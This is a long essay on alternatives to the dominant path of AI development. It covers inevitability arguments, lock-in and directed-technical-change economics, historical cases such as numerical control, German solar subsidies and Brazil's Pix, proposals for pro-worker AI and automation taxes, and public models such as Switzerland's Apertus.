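# Public AI, tool AI and democratic control of computing power: alternatives to the present path of AI development

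## What "AI is inevitable" claims, and what would count as an alternative

Public AI, tool AI and democratic control of computing power are proposed alternatives to the present path of artificial intelligence (AI) development, in which a few private companies build ever larger general-purpose systems. Supporters of public AI want publicly funded systems whose operators answer to the public. Supporters of tool AI want systems that perform bounded tasks while people choose the goals and take the actions. Campaigners for democratic control focus on the data centres that AI systems run on, and want voters or their representatives to have a say in what companies build there and what they use it for.

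The present path is fairly recent. In *Is Another AI Possible?* (2025), a report that draws on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, the communication scholar Rahman writes that universities were the main source of AI models until 2014. In 2024, companies working alone produced 55 of the models that Stanford counted as notable, and companies with a university or government partner produced another six. Universities alone produced almost none.

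Many people nonetheless talk as if AI will develop in a given form whatever governments, firms or publics decide. This is the inevitability narrative. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), a paper that classifies challenges to the narrative, points out that speakers often invoke inevitability to argue that others must adopt AI products or prepare for speculative ones. If the narrative is true, the proposals above are futile, so it matters exactly what these speakers are claiming.

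### Some technical terms

An AI service depends on several layers, known as the AI stack: chips and data centres, data, models, and applications. Rahman adds a layer underneath for the metals in the chips. Compute is the processing power used across these layers. Engineers often measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Stanford's estimates, which Rahman reproduces, put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $79 million and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests, and the operator pays for each request.

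Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its maker may keep the training data and code secret. The maker of a fully open model also publishes the code, the documentation and either the training data or the means to recreate that data, so another team could in principle reproduce the model.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts with little human direction. A tool answers a question, makes a prediction or performs one bounded task, and leaves the goals and the actions to people. The distinction is not always clear, because a company can sell the same model in either form.

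### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that AI is inevitable may mean only that AI research will continue (the research claim). They may mean that the research will produce general agents and a few firms will build them (the form claim). Or they may mean that nobody can govern the result (the control claim).

The research claim is plausible, because researchers in many countries know the methods and stopping all of them would take far more agreement than anyone has reached. But it is much weaker than the other two claims. Aviation research was also going to continue, but that did not determine whether airlines would be public or private, or whether governments could license pilots.

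Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made all three claims in a single paragraph of an essay that he published on 26 January 2026. (In Fortune, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for the remedies than for the warnings.) The idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", writes Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

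- The formula for powerful AI is so simple that it nearly emerges by itself from data and raw computation, and its creation was "probably inevitable" once humanity had the transistor.
- If one company does not build it, others will do so almost as fast.
- If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to enforce a halt on them.

The first step supports the research claim but does little for the form claim. It may even count against it, because if the recipe is that simple, a public laboratory can follow it too. The number of builders stays small because computation is expensive. The other two steps form a separate argument about competition, which needs its own evidence.

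In the next paragraph Amodei gives up the strong version of the control claim. He describes a path to "slight moderation", in which democracies deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, use the time gained to build more carefully, and put their own companies under a common legal framework. He then says that US policymakers have largely rejected even these measures, and blames the money to be made. So the obstacle he ends with is political. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Institutions that are too slow today might still govern a technology if they sped up or its development slowed.

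Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, went further in May 2023 and denied the control claim outright. He asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would write safety rules, set standards and issue a limited number of licences to model developers (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*). His proposal was still consistent with the form claim, since limiting the licences would limit the number of developers. Vertesi and colleagues are suspicious of the request because incumbents who help write the rules can write them to disadvantage newcomers. Rahman adds that Altman was meanwhile lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act.

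Companies selling AI make a cruder version of the claim. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer said that companies which do not embrace AI fast enough will "get left behind", according to a CNBC headline that *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* cites. Even if she is right that AI will keep improving, a company could keep up by running an open-weight model on its own machines or buying a tool built for its one task. Her warning favours the large general products only if the listener assumes that "AI" means those products.

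Vertesi and colleagues explain why such talk can work even when the forecast is vague. People who believe in a promised future invest in it. Their money pays for chips and data centres, which make that future look more certain and the industry harder to abandon, even if individual companies fail. Setbacks then look like obstacles that more investment will remove. Tech Policy Press' *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* describes the inevitability frame as representing endless opportunity with no downside for investors. The forecast may still be correct, but it is partly self-fulfilling, so its success so far is weak evidence that the outcome was fixed from the start.

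### What the critics would build instead

The usual rebuttal is as ambiguous as the claim. *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon, 2025) opens with the statement that AI "is not inevitable", which on its own could be a denial of any of the three claims. Critics also differ widely in how much they say about what should exist instead.

The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, mainly disputes the form claim in *Artificial Power* (2025). It says that large technology companies noticed around 2012 that existing algorithms improved with more data and compute. These companies already had more of both than anyone else, so they hired the talent and pushed research towards scale. On this account, bigger models became dominant partly because they suited the firms that could afford to build them. *Artificial Power* also predicts that an AI bubble will burst,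 but its argument doesn't depend on that prediction, because the institute says that accepting the industry's path would be a mistake whether or not the technology works.

Its roadmap has five parts. Four concern organising and restricting: campaigning on the economic interests of working people, building up labour organising, enacting firm rules that don't rely on companies to assess themselves, and connecting advocates who now work on separate issues. The fifth calls for public-centred innovation "without AI at the center". The executive summary also describes the society the institute wants, with good jobs, a strong safety net and fair competition, but it doesn't give a design for a model, a budget or an institution to run a model.

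Masoumeh Iran Mansouri and David Bailey take a harder line in *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), published in the journal Global Political Economy. They argue that AI is irredeemably harmful and that people can contest it even though it seems inevitable. In a follow-up article that August, Bailey and Mansouri (2025) listed ways people are doing so, including legal measures such as the EU's AI Act and authors' copyright suits, and private choices such as users gradually leaving the language app Duolingo after it adopted AI. They also cited the 2023 strike in which Hollywood screenwriters won a commitment that studios would not replace script writing with AI, and protesters in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them.

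The screenwriters' strike is good evidence against the control claim, at least within one industry, because an organised group changed how powerful employers could use AI, but it doesn't show that a different kind of AI is available. Bailey and Mansouri call for "a more sustained consideration of alternatives" but name no system to build, and they concede that unfettered rollout remains the most likely outcome. If AI is irredeemably harmful, a publicly owned model would be no improvement, and the alternative is less AI. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) also focuses on control but has milder aims, calling for clear rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers.

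Rahman is the most specific of these critics. He would treat AI in public services as a utility, as many places treat water. Public institutions would maintain open-source models. A trust fund would pay for research centres, datasets and compute, drawing on taxes on large technology companies, public subsidies and appropriations by Congress. Regulators would consult municipal boards of experts, civil society representatives and affected groups, and the boards would require audits of the algorithms. He suggests starting with pilot centres.

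He also points to existing projects. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, trains its own speech recognition and speech synthesis to help revive the Māori language, and keeps control of the recordings. Academic researchers trained ClinicalBERT, a model for health data, on a single chip. More than 900 US communities run public broadband networks, and the one in Chattanooga, Tennessee, uses its surplus to give low-income residents free internet. The broadband cases are analogies, since a city can lay cable without matching the spending of a global industry. Rahman acknowledges that cooperative cloud services can't yet supply the compute for large-scale training, and he describes the movement as a whole as "nascent, frugal, decentralized, and scattered".

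### Possible and feasible

An alternative path is possible if it could exist, and feasible if identified actors could take it with means they have or could get.

Refuting the claim that AI is inevitable takes much less proof than making the case for a particular alternative. "Inevitable" means that nothing else could happen, so one possible alternative is enough to refute it. Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal argue this way in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, saying that viable open-source projects show AI development needs no monopoly. They add that an alternative requires only directions and principles, not a blueprint. That is a fair answer to "inevitable", but it gives a finance minister little to act on. The article also acknowledges that unequal access to data hosting and large-scale computing holds these projects back.

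Te Hiku's speech system disproves the claim that only giant firms can make useful AI, but not the claim that giant firms will build general agents anyway. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of inevitability comes from failing to separate these two claims. An alternative that exists alongside the dominant path gives people a choice, but stopping or redirecting that path takes something more, such as a rule, a shortage of compute or a loss of customers.

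Anyone who claims an alternative is feasible has to say who would act, with what money and authority, and how the arrangement would outlast its founders. Rahman's examples show how hard it is to make such arrangements last. The US government created a programme to make internet connections affordable and later defunded it, and he warns that a new government could dismantle public AI too. He doubts that nationalising Amazon or regulating OpenAI as a utility would meet the world's needs, even if "a series of political miracles" made it possible.

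Still, claims that another path is possible have a practical use. De Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal observe that if the pace of AI development is predetermined, politics is only a performance. Voters who believe the pace is predetermined won't ask for an alternative, and officials then have no reason to fund one. Showing that another path could exist may prompt someone to work out whether it is feasible.

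### Five questions for every proposal

1. Has anyone built it? A system with regular users counts for more than a pilot, and a pilot for more than a plan. Te Hiku's tools exist, whereas Rahman's utility is still a proposal.

2. What does it cost, and how much money has anyone committed? In 2023 private investors put $72.4 billion into AI in the United States, against about $5.3 billion in public grants and contracts, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1. (Rahman's summary sets the same public figure against the $109.1 billion of private investment in 2024, which mixes two years and makes the gap look wider.) The ratio matters a great deal for a public rival to the largest models and hardly at all for a speech recogniser in one language. Running costs belong in the sum as well, because a model that nobody can afford to run serves no one.

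3. What does it still need from the dominant firms? Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud market, by Rahman's account, so a publicly owned model may run on rented private machines. It also needs a route to users. The AI Now Institute cites OpenAI's offer to buy Google's Chrome browser as a sign that even well-funded newcomers depend on the giants for distribution.

4. Would users and states choose it under competition? Users compare a public service with whatever else is on their phones. States compare themselves with rivals, and Bailey and Mansouri suspect that the EU, which plans to triple its data-processing capacity, may drop its own rules to keep up. A proposal that works only if everyone else slows down has to explain why they would.

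5. Does it change what people build, or only who owns it? A government could buy the chips, train the same general agent and put a public logo on it. That would move the profits and perhaps the accountability, and leave any danger in the agent itself where it was. A private company that sold only narrow tools would do the reverse. Vertesi and colleagues would press this question hardest, since they count the wish for a "nationalist" AI project among the debates that leave the underlying networks of money and power unexamined.

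## How a technology's direction is set and how it has been changed

Economists have two models of how one technology comes to dominate another. Both are relevant to whether AI could have taken a different path and to what it would take to leave the present one.

### Lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) described a market in which two technologies compete and each improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. This may happen because makers learn from practice, or because users benefit from one another. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, where a railway benefits more from a given track width if the lines it connects to use the same one.

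In a small version of the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose technology A or technology B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone, and anyone facing a tie chooses the technology they originally preferred.

At first people choose what they like. But suppose five have chosen A and two have chosen B. The next person prefers B, yet she would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and only 10 + 2 = 12 from B, so she takes A. That widens A's lead, so everyone after her takes A too. Any lead of more than 2 has this effect.

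The contest between technologies A and B is like a coin-tossing game that ends when one side is three ahead, which takes nine tosses on average. They start with equal chances. If the first adopter to arrive happens to prefer A, A's chance of winning rises to two in three, and with a lead of two it is five in six. The order in which adopters arrive therefore decides the outcome. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that under such returns the market eventually locks in to one technology. Under constant returns, where earlier adopters don't make a technology more attractive to later ones, each group keeps choosing its favourite and the market stays split.

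The winner may not be the better technology. Suppose A stops improving after 20 adopters, whereas B would have kept improving up to 100. With B stuck at two adopters, someone who prefers B gets a payoff of 28 from A but only 12 from B. She would get 110 from a fully developed B, but nobody wants to be its third adopter while A offers more.

The example also shows why timing matters to a government that prefers B. When A led by three, paying the next B-lover 1 would have given B a chance again, though A would still have been more likely to win. Once A has matured, the government has to pay 16 B-lovers, giving the first 16 and each later one 1 less, for a total of 136. After that, B-lovers choose B without payment.

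Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change a locked-in path. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur wrote that knowing supply and demand isn't enough to predict which technology will win. This counts against the inevitability narrative, because a locked-in technology looks inevitable afterwards even though, in the model, nobody could have predicted it.

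Expectations make lock-in worse. Someone who prefers B but expects A to end up three adopters ahead will choose A on the first day, because A's value of 8 plus 3 for the expected lead is more than B's 10. If enough people believe an announcement that A is inevitable, A can become locked in without having had a lead beforehand.

It's unclear how much of this applies to AI. The dominant methods do have increasing returns, since engineers learn them, chip designers build for them and investors fund them. But a company that can switch to another supplier's model in an afternoon is not locked in to its current supplier, though it may be locked in to a kind of product. And the important early adopters of AI are a few very large companies, whose choices are neither small nor random.

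### Redirecting research

In Arthur's model, technologies improve because people adopt them. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models the researchers who improve them. Its economy uses a dirty input and a clean one, and researchers work on whichever they expect to be more profitable. That depends on prices, market size and existing knowledge, since new work builds on old. If the dirty technology starts ahead, researchers keep choosing it and the gap grows.

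In a much simpler example than theirs, suppose a year of research improves either technology by 10 per cent, and the dirty one is worth 100 and the clean one 40. Researchers add 10 by working on the dirty technology and only 4 by working on the clean one, so in the first year a subsidy of more than 6 moves them to the clean one. If they all move, the clean technology overtakes the dirty one after ten years and the subsidy can stop. If the government waits ten years before acting, the dirty technology reaches about 259, and the clean one then needs twenty years to catch up.

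Similarly, in the full model, temporary taxes and subsidies can permanently redirect research if the two inputs are close substitutes. Delay increases the economic losses. In an earlier version, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues extended the model to two countries and found that regulation in the North alone might be enough to avoid a global disaster, again if the inputs are close substitutes.

This result is consistent with Arthur's. A small push does not shift a locked-in market, even if it is permanent, but a large enough push can if it lasts until the alternative attracts adopters and researchers by itself. In both models the government has to know which technology it wants to push, which is the hard part for AI.

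### Machine tools: the military as customer

In the late 1940s engineers had two ways to automate machine tools, which cut metal into parts. In record-playback, invented by General Electric in 1946–47, a skilled machinist made a part while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. The other method, numerical control, started from a mathematical model of the part, which a programmer turned into cutting commands. This let managers move decisions that record-playback left to the machinist into a programming office.

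The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control. According to the timeline in *A Survey of SPS* (1976), it gave a first contract to the Parsons Corporation in 1948 and made the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the prime contractor in 1951. MIT demonstrated a prototype in 1952 and gave its results to interested companies for free in 1953. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of teaching notes, reports that the military spent $62 million on development alone and that the machines still performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

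The historian David Noble told this story in *Forces of Production* (1984) to attack the idea that technology develops independently of human choices. He argued that other methods were just as promising and that industry rejected them because they left control of production with skilled workers. The book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*.

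Kuttner and Fallows both objected to it in *The New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Ann Arbor, agreed that the aerospace plants in the study had separated programming from cutting. But such plants had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines. He wrote that numerical control was mostly used in small job shops, where its effect was the opposite of deskilling. Fallows admired the history but disagreed with the implication that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

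These objections damage Noble's account of what numerical control did to workers. They do much less damage to his account of how it beat record-playback, because a very rich customer paid to develop numerical control for its own reasons and record-playback had no such customer. But record-playback also had technical shortcomings, and nobody knows how it would have fared with $62 million.

### Solar power: paying for the expensive years

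Solar power is the best case for directed technical change. In Our World in Data's price series, a watt of solar panel capacity cost about $106 in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. The price fell by roughly a fifth with each doubling of the world's installed capacity, so early buyers helped make later panels cheaper.

Germany bought a great many solar panels. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar installations about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the wholesale price. Electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge on their bills, which peaked at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017, and the government moved the cost to the federal budget in 2022. The government cut the guaranteed price for new installations as panels became cheaper. The subsidy was therefore temporary in the model's sense, although older installations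 kept their guarantees for the full term.

The solar case has two worrying results for anyone who wants to copy it for AI. First, Germany paid for much of the early market but did not keep the industry. By 2022 China had more than 80 per cent of every stage of panel manufacturing, according to the International Energy Agency, and several German makers had gone bankrupt. Second, cheap solar power did not stop coal use from growing, and the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024.

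Solar also had an advantage that AI lacks. Electricity from solar panels is a very close substitute for electricity from coal, and officials can tell the two apart at the meter.

### Pix: skipping the race

Payment systems have strong network effects, because a means of payment is of little use if shops don't take it. When Brazil's central bank launched its instant payment system, Pix, in November 2020, it required every bank and payment firm with more than 500,000 accounts to join, and made payments free for individuals. This gave Pix, which corresponds to B in the worked example, a lead from the start.

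Economists at the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2022 that about 114 million people, or 67 per cent of Brazilian adults, had made or received a Pix payment within 15 months of its launch. Merchants paid an average of 0.22 per cent of the transaction, compared with more than 1 per cent for debit cards and up to 2.2 per cent for credit cards. By 2024 Brazilians were making nearly 64 billion Pix payments a year.

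Pix is a public option that succeeded against competitors, so it answers the fourth question facing any alternative to the present path of AI. It shows that a public body can overcome network effects with a rule instead of a large budget. But the central bank already had legal authority over every firm it needed, and moving money between accounts is a stable, well-understood task. A public AI agency would have neither advantage. Pix's success also brought foreign opposition. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil's trade practices that covered electronic payment services.

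### AI that extends workers' abilities

Some economists want to redirect AI the way governments redirected energy research. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford set out the problem in a 2022 essay, "The Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He argued that when machines imitate workers, they become substitutes for them, and the workers lose bargaining power to whoever controls the machines. If machines let workers do things they couldn't do before, the workers remain necessary and can claim a share of the gains. He thought technologists, business people and policymakers all had too much incentive to choose imitation.

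In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) turned this into a programme. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they sort technologies into five types.

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
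| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter that lets a technician do a job that once needed several specialists | Up for entrants, perhaps down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Up | Yes |

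The first two are ambiguous because of prices. If electricians work twice as fast, the price of an installation may fall so far that they earn less. Task-creating technology escapes this by generating demand for expertise that hardly anyone yet has. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. (After 1980, however, much of the new work went to people with more formal education, and not to the factory and office workers whom machines had displaced.)

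Acemoglu and his co-authors give two examples of AI tools in use. Schneider Electric has an assistant that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults, and its engineers reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time. A Chinese delivery platform added a voice chatbot for couriers with hearing impairments, who have to phone customers to get into buildings. These couriers' ratings had been worse than their colleagues', and the chatbot closed the gap. There is much less evidence on pay. There are no data on how the Schneider tool affects wages, and Acemoglu and his co-authors concede that it could increase competition among technicians.

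Even if such tools are good for firms too, firms may not buy more of them, partly because a firm has to share its profits with workers who are hard to replace. Managers may then automate even when this reduces total output, because the owners get a larger share of what is produced. The leading AI companies also have business models built around automation, and start-ups build what those companies will buy. Many AI researchers also see machines that surpass people at everything as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson observe that people can use the expected arrival of such machines to argue against almost any other long-term investment, which is Arthur's point about expectations.

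Their case also depends on current AI working better as a collaborator than as a replacement. A tool has to be right nearly all the time to replace an expert, but not to advise one. The argument is reasonable for now, but it weakens as agents become more reliable.

They propose nine kinds of policy:

- using public money in health care and education to steer what developers build
- hiring AI experts into government
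- funding research on how people and AI work together (some combinations do worse than either alone)
- running prize competitions instead of buying to a fixed specification
- taxing labour and equipment more equally
- enforcing antitrust law against dominant AI firms
- giving workers a voice in how employers use AI
- giving people more control over AI trained on their work
- loosening occupational licences, so that a nurse with a good tool may do some of a doctor's tasks

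The first has the most money behind it. US government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion the country spent on health care in 2023, and public funds cover 92 per cent of spending on schools. It also has a precedent in electronic health records. About 10 per cent of US hospitals had them in 2009, when Congress passed a law with incentives and penalties, and nearly all had them within a decade.

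### Does the tax code favour automation?

The proposal to change the tax code has the most detailed evidence. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) put the effective tax rate on US labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. They found that the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. Roughly half of the fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner.

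Suppose a worker can do a task for $95 before tax and a machine can do it for $100. If taxes add $30 to the worker's cost and $5 to the machine's, the firm compares $125 with $105 and buys the machine, although the worker was cheaper before tax. Acemoglu and colleagues call such cases "so-so automation". Society loses little by going without the machine and gains a lot by keeping the worker employed.

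In their model, the best tax rates are about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Adopting these rates would raise employment by 4 per cent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent, but would improve welfare by only the equivalent of 0.38 per cent of consumption. If that reform is politically impossible, they suggest a tax on automating tasks that people still do comparatively well. With a tax of 10.15 per cent, firms would automate a task only when doing so cut costs by more than that, and employment would rise by 1.14 per cent.

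The economists who discussed the paper at Brookings doubted its numbers more than the direction of its result. The result depends heavily on how much the supply of capital responds to tax. Acemoglu and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.65, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the share of returns that savers keep brings 0.65 per cent more capital. Eric Zwick pointed to estimates between 6 and 14. Robert Hall said that if the figure were infinite, a long-standing assumption, the best capital tax would be around 10 per cent, about what the US was already charging. Acemoglu replied that the estimates from the best studies are near 0.7, but admitted that the evidence is noisy.

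Zwick also said that firms that bought more equipment in response to faster write-offs raised their total wage bills, and that employment in the places affected held steady or grew. Another study found that such firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Zwick's evidence is closer to a direct test than anything in the model, and it suggests that cheap equipment often comes with more work for people.

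The law changed in 2025, when Congress expanded "bonus depreciation", the rule that allows fast write-offs. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a short summary of the research, had recommended cutting it back. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that the new rules merely treat machines like wages, which firms have always deducted at once. He adds that a fast write-off delays tax instead of cancelling it, so the 5 per cent figure is too low, and that corporate profits are taxed twice, at a top combined rate of about 40 per cent.

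The tax burden on equipment fell after 2000, as Zwick accepts. It's far less certain that equal tax rates would change what AI companies build. None of the studies in the debate measures this effect, and Olivier Blanchard complained at the same meeting that there was little direct evidence that relative taxes affect automation at all.

### Can officials tell which systems help workers?

A tax on automation would be hard to apply, as Lawrence Katz noted in his comment on Acemoglu and colleagues. Tax authorities can tell a building from a machine and a machine from software, but they can't readily tell software that helps an accountant from software that replaces one. Even an honest expert might misjudge a technology's effect on jobs. Driverless lorries look like so-so automation, Katz wrote, but cheaper long-distance transport could create new markets and more local driving jobs. In France,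 automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, so discouraging it there could reduce employment. Zwick expected firms to relabel their purchases, as they already do to get faster write-offs, and predicted that this would create plenty of work for accountants.

Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, thinks the concept itself is the problem. Expertise commands high pay because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability also makes that capability less valuable. Education has the same effect, yet nobody calls universal literacy anti-worker. He notes that even the proposal's example of a teaching aid could either make teachers more valuable or let less skilled people do teachers' jobs. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* makes a related complaint that the calculation for self-checkout machines, supposedly a clear case of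 so-so automation, leaves out what else the cashiers could be doing.

The proposal's supporters concede much of this. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that it is hard to target such work "in the abstract". They compare a coaching app for cleaners with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss its delivery drivers, guess that the technology is much the same, and attribute the difference to the employer's intent. In their history, they describe numerical control both as a machine that automated factory work and as a source of new skilled jobs. Officials in 1950 could not have known how to classify it, and historians still disagree.

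Some policies don't require anyone to distinguish technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them. Lower payroll taxes make every worker cheaper to employ, whatever software they use, but they reduce government revenue. Johnson has called a tax on compute worth considering as a way to slow automation. This tax wouldn't require that distinction either, but it would raise the price of AI that assists electricians as well as AI meant to replace them.

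Public buyers are in a better position than tax officials. A school system can try a teaching aid in some classrooms, see whether teachers and pupils do better, and cancel the contract if they don't. It can also set staffing levels in the contract, which a tax code can't do. But someone has to specify the goal correctly. The 2009 law on health records paid hospitals to adopt software. Nearly all did, but that doesn't show the software made doctors and nurses better at their jobs.

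## Public models: what makes them public, how one is built and who runs it

Governments can steer the AI that companies build, but they can also fund their own models, as several have. Switzerland has documented its model, Apertus, well enough for outsiders to follow its development from the raw data through to its use. But a state could fund a model and still give the public no say in it and no way to use it, so "public" needs a careful definition.

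### What makes a model public

Three groups published definitions of public AI in 2024 that later proposals build on. The Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers and technologists, wants everyone to have access to the system, the public to have ultimate control over it, and the system to remain a public good permanently, so that nobody can buy it and close it. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, wants developers to release open components, serve needs that the market neglects, and favour uses in the public interest. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, wants the government to own and operate parts of the AI stack and to regulate private AI companies as utilities.

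The main disagreement is over ownership. Mozilla's definition could cover an open model from a charity or even a company, whereas Vanderbilt's public option has to belong to the state. The network's definition falls between the two, depending on who counts as accountable to the public. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for the network, includes governments, national laboratories, public utilities, universities and nonprofits. Nonprofits are the doubtful entry on that list, since voters can't dismiss their boards and OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

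*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, treats publicness as a matter of degree and sets out a "gradient of publicness" with six levels. It considers a project's attributes (whether people can access and reuse it), its functions (whether it serves a public purpose) and who controls it.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
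| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open components that a company gives away | PyTorch, Meta's software for building models |
| 2 | A company's platform that also serves public goals | Hugging Face Hub, where developers share models |
| 3 | Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Public datasets, benchmarks and tools | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech |
| 5 | A fully open AI system that relies on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle |
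| 6 | An AI system with public data, models and computers | Alia, from Spain |

Apertus came out four months after the white paper, but by the paper's criteria it belongs at level 6 with Alia. Public universities built it on a public supercomputer and published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the data. OLMo is just as open but is one level lower because its makers depend on commercial computing.

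The gradient helps identify which layer of a project is still private. It is less useful as a ranking, because it combines openness, purpose and control in one number. A start-up may use a level 3 supercomputer to train a closed model. Level 6 is less independent than it sounds, since both Alia and Apertus were trained on Nvidia chips. A high level also doesn't mean that citizens have much control. Three researchers lead Apertus, and the Swiss public influences them only through the government that funds their universities.

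### Public, sovereign and open

"Public AI", "sovereign AI" and "open-source AI" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Openness depends on what the developer publishes and what the licence allows, while sovereignty depends on whose jurisdiction the system falls under. A system is public if public money or institutions support it, the public can use it, and the people running it answer to the public.

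A model can have some of these properties without the others. Mistral, a French AI company, gives France some sovereign capacity but answers to its shareholders. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but Meta alone decides whether there will be another. A ministry that ran a closed model on its own servers would have sovereign AI that citizens could not use or inspect.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), examines the gap between an open licence and a public good. In one foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that a model with an open licence may remain out of reach for most people because the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open software and data that serve development goals, had not certified any AI systems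 at the time of the report. Openness can also conflict with the public interest. In another foreword, two Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring developers to release all their data and weights could make misuse easier.

### Building Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Their main resource was time on Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips and also serves climate researchers and other scientists.

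Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues write in *Apertus* that they began by selecting the training data. They used only openly available data and filtered out toxic text, personal information and material without a permissive licence. They also respected robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. If an owner had only recently started blocking AI companies, the team also removed older copies of the site's pages from the training data.

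Checking the refusals meant fetching an enormous number of robots.txt files, and outside internet providers mistook the traffic from CSCS for an attack. If they had blocked the centre's addresses, other scientists using the same machine would have lost access to services they needed.

The data covers roughly 1,800 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is in languages other than English. The team also used a training method called the Goldfish objective, in which the model never learns to predict some of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a passage. This makes it much harder for the model to recite the passage word for word.

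These rules kept the team from using some useful data that other developers have used. argmin's *Public Intelligence*, a blog post calling for American investment in open models, describes data as a harder problem than people or compute. It points out that companies trained on pirated books and copyrighted images, then claimed fair use. It proposes an "open corpus" that would give developers of open models the same legal access to that material. The Apertus team instead accepted the owners' refusals. Under present law, a model that publishes its sources competes with models that don't.

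Training then took 15 trillion tokens through a model with 70 billion parameters. A common approximation is that each token requires six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. So the total is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Training Apertus took roughly an eightieth of that.

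The final run lasted about three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). At the system's best speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, 4,096 chips would have finished in 59 days. But the team didn't always have that many chips, and the early runs were slow and unstable.

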